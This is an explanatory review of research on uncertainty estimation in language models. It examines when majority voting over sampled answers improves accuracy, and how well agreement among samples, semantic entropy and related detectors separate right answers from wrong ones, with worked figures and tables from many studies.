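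Even perfect calibration would not show which answers are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model gives its leading answer a probability of 95% on each of 1,000 questions, about 50 of those answers are wrong, and its samples agree just as often on those 50 questions as on the other 950. Johnson and colleagues make a similar point with coins. A predictor that cannot tell coins biased towards heads from an equal number biased towards tails, and gives heads a probability of 50% every time, is perfectly calibrated even though 50% is the wrong probability for every coin.

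*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* concludes that current methods measure a model's internal consistency, not whether its answers are true. This is right when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, but it is overstated for questions with one right answer. A wide spread of answers to such a question guarantees that the right one has a limited probability, and a narrow spread is good evidence that the model is right if tests have shown it to be calibrated.

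### When a question has more than one right answer

The guarantees of Tomov and colleagues no longer hold when a question has several right answers, and two recent benchmarks measure how much worse detectors perform on such questions. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one asked for any of several right answers, and one left out information needed to answer it. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models by withholding up to 75% of the answers, most uncertain first, and tracking the accuracy of the rest. In the table, 0 means no better than withholding answers at random and 1 means a perfect ranking.

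| Questions | Semantic entropy | Confidence stated by the model | Best of the 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.589 | 0.611 | 0.644 |
| Several right answers | 0.429 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | 0.444 | 0.422 | 0.453 |
| All three types | 0.425 | 0.319 | 0.426 |

Semantic entropy achieved only about 59% of the possible improvement even in the first row, where the reply from calibration applies best. It did worse on the other rows for two opposite reasons. Questions with several right answers caused false alarms, as in the earlier example of the rivers in France. On unclear questions, the models almost never asked what the user meant. They consistently answered one interpretation, so agreement was high even though the question had no definite answer. Goloburda and colleagues counted every answer to an unclear question as wrong unless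 the model asked for clarification. None of the five models was a reasoning model, so the figures may not apply to newer systems.

Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers and estimated the true distribution from how often each answer appeared with the question's facts in a body of text. For a princess in the film *Frozen*, for example, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so an ideal model would say Elsa two thirds of the time. Existing uncertainty measures were close to random at estimating how far models were from these distributions. This is a demanding standard, because a model that always says Elsa is far from the target distribution but never gives a wrong answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using spread to measure ignorance than against using it to catch false answers.

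Giving a detector information about which questions are ambiguous recovers part of the loss. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) trained a classifier to predict ambiguity and used its output alongside the usual uncertainty measures. This improved error prediction across all the models, datasets and measures in the study. Adding the ambiguity signal improved even combinations of several uncertainty measures, so combining measures was not a substitute for it. The classifier worked best on a dataset in which people had carefully labelled the ambiguous questions.

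## Do a model's wrong answers differ or coincide?

When a question has one right answer, two numbers decide how a vote among many samples turns out. Let p be the probability that one sample is right, and let c be the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. That wrong answer has a probability of c(1 − p), so in the long run the right answer wins the vote if

p > c / (1 + c)

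Let c be the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. If all the wrong samples agree, c is 1 and the right answer needs more than half of all samples to be the most common answer. If the wrong samples spread evenly over three alternatives, c is 1/3 and the right answer needs more than 25%. If c is 1/10, it needs a little over 9%.

A model's wrong answers vary much more on some tasks than on others, and much of the disagreement about voting exists because researchers tested different tasks.

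### Mathematics problems with open answers

Voting does best on problems where a model can go wrong in many ways. For example, Bay and Yearick studied a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 500 competition math problems (MATH-500). For a typical problem, the effective number of answers among its 256 samples was about 13. A single sample was right 27% of the time, while a vote over all 256 was right on 45% of the problems. A vote over 64 samples did nearly as well.

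The right answer had an absolute majority on only 20% of these problems. If the wrong answers on each problem had all been the same, voting would therefore have done worse than taking a single sample.

For GSM8K, Bay and Yearick used logs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The last column gives the share of a single sample's errors that the vote removed.

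| Problems | Model | One sample | Vote | Coverage | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama 3.2 1B | 27% | 45% | 88% | 25% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 70B | 93% | 97% | 100% | 57% |

The largest model gained the fewest percentage points, but its error rate fell by the largest proportion. These models are from 2024, and newer ones have less room to improve on GSM8K.

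The table also shows that on about 43% of the MATH-500 problems, the right answer appeared at least once among the 256 samples but one wrong answer appeared more often. In the same logs, coverage on the MATH problems was 98% for both larger models, although a single sample was right only 27% of the time for the 8B model and 48% for the 70B model. Bay and Yearick could not measure voting on these problems because many of the answers are algebraic expressions that their program could not compare.

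### Does voting in mathematics depend on a checker?

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Consensus is Not Verification* that combining samples produces gains in mathematics because an external checker can filter out wrong answers, "not because agreement signals truth".

Their evidence comes from 128 MATH problems and 128 AIME problems, with 200 samples for each. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the MATH problems and 4% to 76% of the AIME problems. When it was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of the wrong samples on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. With these shares, by the formula above, the right answer would need 39% to 47% of the samples to win the vote on MATH, but only 17% to 39% on AIME.

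These figures overstate how much errors coincide in general, because they come only from problems where the vote failed. A wrong answer can win a vote only if it is fairly common, so the errors on these problems are concentrated. Errors on other problems could be much more scattered.

The explanation also doesn't fit the gains from plain voting, which uses no checker and needs the answer key only to score the result. Voting raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77% to 87%, and in the 2022 experiments it raised PaLM's by about 18 points on the same set. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data, the most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of the MATH problems before any filtering. It is hard to see why it would be right so often if agreement were unrelated to correctness on these problems.

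A checker matters for the problems that the vote gets wrong. If a checker could recognise every correct sample, the 1B Llama model would score 88% on MATH-500 instead of 45%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' argument therefore applies to coverage but doesn't explain why voting works.

### Yes-or-no questions

In their main experiments, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used four sets of questions that would have no automatic checker in practice. They drew 25 samples per question from five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Three of the sets have 100 questions each. The questions in BoolQ are about facts, those in Com2Sense are about whether a described situation makes sense, and those in Predict-the-Future are about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The fourth set is the 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions.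 The table gives accuracy in percent for one sample and then for the vote, at temperature 1.

| Model | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Predict-the-Future | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 | 27.3 → 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 10.1 → 11.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 11.7 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 |
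| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 |

Voting gave no consistent gain on yes-or-no questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider this strong evidence against voting, because they regard such questions as the most favourable setting for it. But errors can't scatter on these questions. There is only one wrong answer, so all wrong samples coincide and c is always 1. On MATH-500 the right answer often won with 30% or 40% of the samples, which is impossible when there are only two answers.

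Voting also had little chance of helping on two of the four sets. The models had almost no information about the future events, and on HLE they did far worse than a coin flip, so their most common answer to most questions was wrong. BoolQ is a fairer test, since the models were usually right. Voting raised accuracy there by 6 points for one model and 2 for another, and barely changed it for the other three. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each voting score is about 8 points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a gain of a few points. The prompt also asked for just the answer. For a model that doesn't reason before it replies, this removes the varied reasoning that self-consistency relies on.

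The drops of more than 20 points on Com2Sense would be the best evidence that voting does harm, but they are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. GPT-OSS-20B's vote failed on 61% of the questions, while its single samples were right 62.5% of the time overall. Both can be true only if the samples were right at least 39% of the time, on average, on the questions where the vote failed. Splits that close should often produce a different winner in a new batch. Yet when the researchers compared batches at two temperatures, the winner on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases. A difference in how the researchers scored single answers and votes might explain the drops better than coinciding errors do.

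### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Multiple-choice questions limit how much errors can scatter, since a four-option question has only three wrong answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science set whose wrong options are meant to be plausible. For each question, it compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote among 64.

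| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but still raised the average because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose the right answer to a question has probability 0.05 and one wrong option has 0.60. A vote among 64 samples lowers accuracy from 5% to almost 0. On another question, the right answer has probability 0.40 and each wrong option has 0.20, so the vote raises accuracy from 40% to about 95%. It would take eleven questions like the first to cancel this gain.

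On four-option questions, voting can raise accuracy by more than it can lower it. Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong option is the most probable. The right option then has a probability below 50%, so the loss is less than 50 points. Voting raises accuracy when the right option is the most probable, which can happen at just over 25%, so the gain can be almost 75 points. The largest measured losses and gains are close to these limits.

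The share of questions harmed is also less surprising because the study counted any drop in accuracy, however small. As shown earlier, a large enough vote lowers accuracy wherever the model's most likely answer is wrong but it can still give the right one. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions and Llama's on about 69%, only slightly more often than voting did harm. If a model gets most questions on a benchmark wrong, voting will therefore tend to harm most of them. The average effect is still the right guide for someone with a single question who doesn't know whether voting helps or hurts on it.

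The average gain depends on the choice of questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* used 47 questions to form its hypotheses and set aside the other 151 to test them. It predicted that voting would hurt accuracy on at least a third of the questions, and on the 151 it did so for 60% with Qwen and 66% with Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 was 31.8% with either one sample or 64. All of its gain across the full 198 questions came from the first 47, which happened to be easier for it and on which its accuracy must have risen from 42% to about 53%. Llama did gain on the 151, from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its single samples were barely better than guessing.

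The share of questions on which voting lowered accuracy also varied by subject. It was about two thirds in chemistry for both models. In physics it was 50% for Qwen and 67% for Llama, and in biology it was 37% for Qwen and 42% for Llama, though there were only 19 biology questions.

Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would raise accuracy over a single sample by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because the study used the same samples to make the choice and to score it. It estimates the realistic maximum gain at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Plain voting captured only a small part of this gain because it uses the same number of samples for every question, while some questions need more and others fewer.

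Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the 2025 tests described earlier, also gained about 3 points on GPQA Diamond, from a starting accuracy twice that of Qwen2.5-7B. Models with very different starting accuracies thus gained roughly 3 to 4 points on this benchmark, compared with 10 or more in several of the mathematics tests. One would expect this if the number of plausible wrong answers limits the gain, but the tests also differ in subject and number of samples.

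### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Adding samples to a vote can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others, and a benchmark's average may show this at some numbers of samples but not at others. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions on physics, general science, common misconceptions and the truth of claims, and averaged each result over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions, voting accuracy rose and then fell as they added samples. When they separated the questions, accuracy rose steadily on those that a vote over unlimited samples would get right and fell steadily on the rest.

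Their simplest model has two-option questions of two kinds. A share α of them are easy, with a probability p₁ above one half that a sample is right. The others are hard, with a probability p₂ below one half. Average accuracy rises and then falls when the easy questions are further from an even split than the hard ones, which means that p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1, and when there are enough easy questions for the first few votes to help. Votes then settle the easy questions before the hard ones. In this case, the best number of samples is approximately

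K* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

An earlier example had half its questions at 80% and half at 45%. The formula gives 8.2 for it, and the best odd number of votes is 9, at which accuracy is 68%. (The theorem as printed reverses the condition on the share of easy questions and would have accuracy in this example rise forever.)

The reverse can also happen. If the hard questions are more lopsided than the easy ones and there are enough of them, accuracy falls at first as samples are added, because the vote quickly stops producing the occasional correct answer on the hard questions. Accuracy then recovers as the vote becomes more reliable on the easy questions, where the margin is smaller.

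Chen and colleagues also predicted the best number of calls by fitting curves to a small number of samples. Fitting the curves requires questions with known answers, so the method can be used to choose the number of calls for a familiar type of question, but not to decide whether to vote on a new one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested a reconstruction of the method on GPQA Diamond. The result depended on which samples were drawn, and the reconstruction had no reliable advantage over a simple baseline. The benchmark's questions varied widely in difficulty, but average accuracy did not rise and then fall, so a mixture of easy and hard questions is not enough to produce that pattern.

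### Long documents

When a model answers questions about a long document, its samples may all be wrong for the same reason, that the model misses the passage containing the answer. *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* (Byerly and Khashabi, 2024) looked for this effect in 651 experiments, using eight models, from small Llama and Qwen models to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and seven datasets whose documents averaged between 3,600 and 18,400 words. Combining eight samples gave a statistically significant improvement over greedy decoding in only three of the 56 pairings of a model with a dataset. The largest improvement was for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose from 20.9 to 25.5 on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

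Byerly and Khashabi blame position bias, the tendency of a model to rely on some parts of its input and neglect others. If a model tends to neglect the middle of a document and the answer is there, all eight samples are likely to miss it. This explanation is plausible, but for six of the seven datasets, GPT-4o picked the reply it judged best from the eight, and no votes were counted. A poor result could therefore come from a poor choice by GPT-4o as well as from shared errors.

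The evidence of harm is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. Combining sampled summaries significantly lowered word overlap with the reference summaries in 19 of 24 cases, but GPT-4o's ratings of overall quality fell significantly in only five. The eight samples were also generated at temperature 1, where a single reply may be worse than the greedy reply used for comparison.

The study used a plain majority vote on only one dataset, QuALITY, which has 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging about 5,200 words. None of the eight models improved significantly on it. This is the study's best evidence about voting, and it agrees with the small gains on other multiple-choice questions.

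### What voting adds for recent models

The available tests of the strongest models of 2026 are small and mostly outside mathematics. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Same Scores, Different Decisions*, 2026) asked models whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. They compared single answers with votes among three answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Jev, a cheaper system that chooses among fixed options. The table gives accuracy on 30 contracts, with one statement per contract, when they sent the same request each time.

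| Model | One answer | Vote among three |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Jev | 80.6% | 80.2% |

On statements from 93 other contracts, with the request worded or arranged differently for each vote, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 0.4. Every change was within its margin of error. Taking a vote among the answers to three identical requests cost three times as much as a single answer.

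If a model were right 60% of the time on every yes-or-no question, a majority vote among three answers would raise that to only 65%. But for some of these errors, no number of votes would have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that on the 93 contracts, statements that a model got wrong in the same way in all twelve calls accounted for 42% of Sonnet's errors, 43% of Terra's, 61% of Gemini's and 74% of Jev's. In the test with identical requests, Gemini gave the same answer all twelve times for each of the 30 statements, so voting could not change the result. Where answers varied, voting overruled a lone right answer about as often as it corrected a lone wrong one.

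A test on video questions had a similar result. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on 172 multiple-choice questions about things that a clip implies but never shows. The three runs scored 76.1%, 78.5% and 80.2%, and their majority vote scored 77.4%. The vote was less than one percentage point, or fewer than two questions, below the runs' average of 78.3%. Saluru concludes that voting hurts, but compares the vote with the best run, which nobody could have identified without the answers. The runs gave different answers on only 31 questions, and voting could make a difference only on those.

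The experiment with emulated voters, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, a majority over five runs misstated the vote share of 16 of 46 groups by more than the average single run did. The paper also reports no significant reduction in the largest errors.

These three tasks depend mainly on judging one text, clip or profile, and the answer is one of a few options. A model that misreads a contract clause will probably misread it again on the next call, and its mistakes can fall on only a few other answers. In long calculations, samples have more chances to go wrong in different ways. The best recent evidence that voting still helps on such problems is the earlier result for GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, where voting removed about two thirds of the model's errors, though on only 30 problems.

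None of these studies tested voting by a 2026 frontier model on mathematics. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried to test three long-reasoning models on its science questions, but one was unavailable from the provider and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. It is therefore unclear whether the strongest models, on questions they still get wrong, give different wrong answers, as the small Llama model often did, or repeat the same one.

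## Does agreement separate right answers from wrong ones?

Suppose ten samples all answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. If the samples were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, whichever answer is true, their agreement would multiply the odds of "yes" by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

Samples from one model share its mistakes, so the strength of their evidence is the likelihood ratio of the whole batch. If a model's ten samples are unanimous on 90% of the questions it answers correctly and on 30% of those it answers wrongly, unanimity multiplies the odds that the answer is right by only 3. If those odds were even beforehand, a unanimous answer has a 25% chance of being wrong, while the witness calculation would put that chance at about one in a million.

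With these numbers, disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. The samples differ on 10% of the questions with right answers and 70% of those with wrong ones, so any disagreement divides the odds that the answer is right by 7. If the odds were even before, the answer now has a 12.5% chance of being right.

### What agreement was worth for GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured agreement among repeated samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and drew batches of 50 samples per question at temperature 1. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, and the samples totaled 265,000. For each batch, Ding recorded the agreement rate and whether the most common answer was right.

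Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every setting, but the rank correlation between the two was only 0.20 to 0.59. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) These values understate the signal somewhat, because an answer can only be right or wrong. If half the answers are right, even a perfect signal would have a correlation of only about 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, calculated AUROC values from Ding's published data, which ranged from 0.61 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.85 for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. For all three models, AUROC was higher on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers and wrong answers can vary more, than on the four-option questions of GPQA.

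GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that Ding calls the frontier model, had the highest agreement on GPQA and the weakest link between agreement and accuracy. Its agreement rate was at least 0.8 on 77% of the GPQA batches. Keeping only the answers from those batches lowered its error rate by just 4 percentage points, from 52% to 48%.

The counts that Zhang and colleagues report make it possible to work out what complete unanimity among 50 samples was worth on GPQA.

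| Model | Unanimous when right | Unanimous when wrong | Unanimity multiplies the odds by | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 40% | 1.6 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 18% | 2.7 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 31% | 9% | 3.4 | 83% |

The last row is based on 92 unanimous batches, 16 of them wrong, so its multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6. Even 6 is a tiny fraction of the multiplier 50 independent witnesses would provide.

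Ding repeated part of the comparison with a single prompt and a recorded model version, using 20 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each got 48% of the questions right, but average agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1 mini. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was again lower for GPT-4.1 (0.35 against 0.41), but the difference was not significant with so few questions. The evidence that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more without being more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that its agreement was a worse guide to accuracy.

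A small test of Anthropic's models on the same 48 questions, with ten samples per question, had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 and was right on 58% of the questions. When its agreement was at least 0.8, it was right 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63% of all the questions and on 80% of those where its agreement was at least 0.8. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.3 for Opus and by more than 2 for Sonnet.

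Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions may come from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions into two further orders, GPT-4.1 favoured the same answer in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Both models chose option D less often than chance, whatever its text. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some of the unanimous answers marked wrong may be correct.

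For GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, agreement correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.31) than did the model's stated confidence (0.21) or the probability it gave to its answer being true (0.19), but 50 questions are too few to establish that ranking. In a simulation on the existing samples, stopping once a consensus formed cut the average batch from 50 samples to 20 without raising the error rate.

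Agreement was less useful for deciding when to call a more expensive model. Ding simulated a system that passed questions with low agreement up to GPT-4.1. The system was right at most 36% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 mini was right 40% of the time when it answered every question. The low-agreement questions may well have been the hard ones, but GPT-4.1 was no better at answering them.

### Errors that every sample repeats

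On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, with agreement of at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples right. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors of this kind separately from other errors. For each question, they took a model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples matched it in meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

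They then built two test sets for each model, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both contained the same numbers of wrong and right answers. The table gives AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
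| The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Classifier on internal states, trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall in semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors whose samples all match, so the entropy of these errors is at or near zero, the lowest possible value. As *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out, a wrong answer that appears in all the samples then has the same score as a reliable one. A right answer can therefore tie with a self-consistent error but cannot look safer. If the samples disagree on a share u of the right answers and never on the errors,

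AUROC = (1 − u) / 2

because a tie counts as half a success and every other pair counts as a failure. This can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 would mean that the samples disagreed on about 8% of the right answers. (One of the eight combinations of model and dataset reached 0.54, probably because the researchers drew separate samples to compute the entropy.)

The losses of the other detectors are more informative, since the definition doesn't mention token probabilities or internal states. We should still expect part of the loss for token probabilities, because an answer that appears in every sample must have a high total probability. That doesn't directly explain why the classifiers on internal states lost 0.06 to 0.14 across four models and two datasets, even when their training questions came from the same dataset as the test.

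These classifiers still had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, well above guessing. The models' internal states therefore contain information about these errors that the samples lack. Adding a second model's internal states usually improved detection further.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for such information in a model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer. They distinguish "stubborn" hallucinations, which a model repeats, from "transient" ones, which vary. Their hypothesis is that a model learns true facts from many contexts, so its answers survive small disturbances, while a stubborn error depends on brittle memorisation. They add random noise to the numerical form of the question and compute

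score = size of the original gradient × (1 − cosine similarity of the original and disturbed gradients)

The score is high when noise turns the gradient in a different direction. Liew and colleagues report that it detects errors better than entropy and methods based on internal representations. But their theory supports the score only loosely, because it assumes that the original gradient is zero, which would make the score zero for facts and errors alike. The case for the method therefore depends on its test results. Using it also requires access to the model's weights.

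### What happens as models improve

Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but on SciQ the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this trend continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of all errors as models get larger.

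That would make disagreement less useful for finding errors, but unanimous answers could still become more reliable. In an invented example, a small model answers 100 questions and makes 30 inconsistent errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and 40 of its 60 right answers are unanimous. A larger model makes 10 errors of each kind, and 70 of its 80 right answers are unanimous. Disagreement flags three quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's. But the share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls from 20% (10 of 50) to 12.5% (10 of 80).

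The mix of errors also affects how good a detector looks on a benchmark. Let s be the share of errors that are self-consistent. If the right answers are the same in both comparisons, then

AUROC on all errors = s × AUROC on self-consistent errors + (1 − s) × AUROC on inconsistent errors

With semantic entropy's values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this gives 0.84 if 10% of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 if half are. So the same method can score well on one set of questions and badly on another, even if it handles each kind of error the same way in both.

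TruthfulQA is a natural test because its questions target common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five samples per question and found an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. The difference was in the expected direction, but the AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers on internal states. The errors weren't selected for consistency, so the low score doesn't follow by definition.

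### Stability and correctness

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked whether detectors respond to wrong answers or to unstable ones. They gave 16 older open models several versions of each multiple-choice question, reordering the options or worked examples or paraphrasing the text. They called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice. This measures stability across prompts, which can differ from agreement among samples for one prompt.

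They tested four detectors, including an adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. For each model, they compared a detector's average scores on right and wrong answers, and on stable and unstable ones. They then tested whether each difference was statistically significant across the 16 models. Scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

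The split was clearest on TruthfulQA, where all four detectors separated stable answers from unstable ones but none separated right answers from wrong ones. Most errors on TruthfulQA were stable. Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, had many more unstable errors, and three of the four detectors separated right from wrong on it. On Wiki-FACTOR, which uses facts from Wikipedia, the SelfCheckGPT adaptation separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than it separated stable answers from unstable ones.

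Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors identify consistency and not correctness. Their results support a weaker claim, that detectors track stability more dependably than correctness and track correctness only where the two are correlated. The test also compares averages, so it doesn't measure how well a detector ranks individual answers. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than the test shows.

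*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) argues that models make high-certainty errors even when they have learned the right answer. It reports such errors in Mistral, Gemma and Llama models, using several measures of certainty, and finds that certainty was a poorer guide to errors in models trained to follow instructions. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, Mistral models made more high-certainty errors at temperature 0.5 than at 1. This is unsurprising, since a lower temperature makes samples more alike, but it shows that the errors didn't depend on one setting. *HACK* (2025) reports the same temperature result in almost the same words, so it is probably not an independent confirmation.

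### How much agreement does a fixed preference explain?

Most of 50 samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. Zhang and colleagues asked how much of this agreement would occur if each sample were an independent draw from a fixed probability distribution over answers. The model in the earlier bridge example, which gives the wrong year with probability 0.7, will typically give that year in about 70% of independent samples.

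For each batch in which a wrong answer won, they estimated the model's preference from the other batches for the same question. They then simulated many batches of independent votes with that preference and kept those in which a wrong answer won. Their ratio is the average agreement in these simulated batches divided by the average agreement in the real ones. A ratio of 0.6 means that a fixed preference reproduces 60% of the agreement on wrong answers.

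| Models | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family, from Ding's data | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
| Five open Qwen and Gemma models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

Much of this agreement arises because the models tend to give particular wrong answers. When the simulation spread the wrong votes evenly across the wrong answers, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 family.

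The results for the open models are what one would expect from independent samples. Zhang and colleagues drew four batches of 32 samples per question from each model, with a fixed prompt and temperature, and a fixed preference reproduced all the agreement on wrong answers. The values slightly above 1 come from estimating each preference from only three other batches.

For the GPT-4.1 family, some agreement remains unexplained, especially on AIME. Zhang and colleagues say they can't tell whether this comes from the models or from the way the samples were collected, because course participants collected all the GPT-4.1 data with their own prompts, while the researchers collected all the open-model data with a fixed procedure.

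Differences between prompts could produce the gap on their own. Suppose half the participants' prompts lead a model to answer 17 in 90% of samples, and the other half lead it to answer 24 in 90% of samples. Each batch would have about 90% agreement. But a preference estimated from many batches together would be split between 17 and 24, and batches simulated from it would have only about 50% agreement. The ratio would be less than 0.6, even though the samples within each batch were independent.

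Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the preference varied from batch to batch. On AIME, it produced 1.4 to 2.1 times as much agreement as the real data. That is too much for the simulation to be an accurate model of what happened, but it shows that variation between batches could be enough to explain the gap. Strong agreement on a wrong answer therefore requires only a strong preference for that answer, and the ratio doesn't show where the preference came from.

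### Checking agreement against known answers

The multipliers for GPT-4.1 on GPQA don't carry over to other models or tasks. Anyone who wants to use agreement as a confidence score therefore has to measure accuracy at each agreement rate on questions with known answers:

1. Collect several hundred questions that resemble the ones the system will face, with answers that someone has checked.
2. Draw samples with the same model version, prompt, temperature and batch size that the system will use.
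3. For each question, record the agreement rate and whether the most common answer is right.
4. Group the questions by agreement rate, for example below 60%, 60 to 79%, 80 to 99%, and 100%, and calculate the accuracy in each group.
5. If the system needs a threshold for accepting answers, choose it on half of the questions and measure its accuracy on the other half.

Ding's GPQA results show how well a single threshold of 80% agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. The last column is calculated from the other figures and each model's overall accuracy.

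| Model | Batches at or above 80% agreement | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step | 59% | 72% | 38% |

A system that needed 90% accuracy couldn't rely on this threshold with any of the three. If it only had to flag the answers that most needed review, GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning would be the best choice, because it had the largest difference in accuracy between the two groups.

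The number of questions in the highest group limits how much confidence the check can justify. If 95 of 100 unanimous answers are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. To show that fewer than 1% of unanimous answers are wrong, the check would need about 300 unanimous answers with no errors.

The questions also have to be as hard as the real ones. If unanimity multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 3, a unanimous answer is right 92% of the time when the model's overall accuracy is 80%, but only 75% of the time when it is 50%. The multiplier can also fall if the real questions involve more misconceptions.

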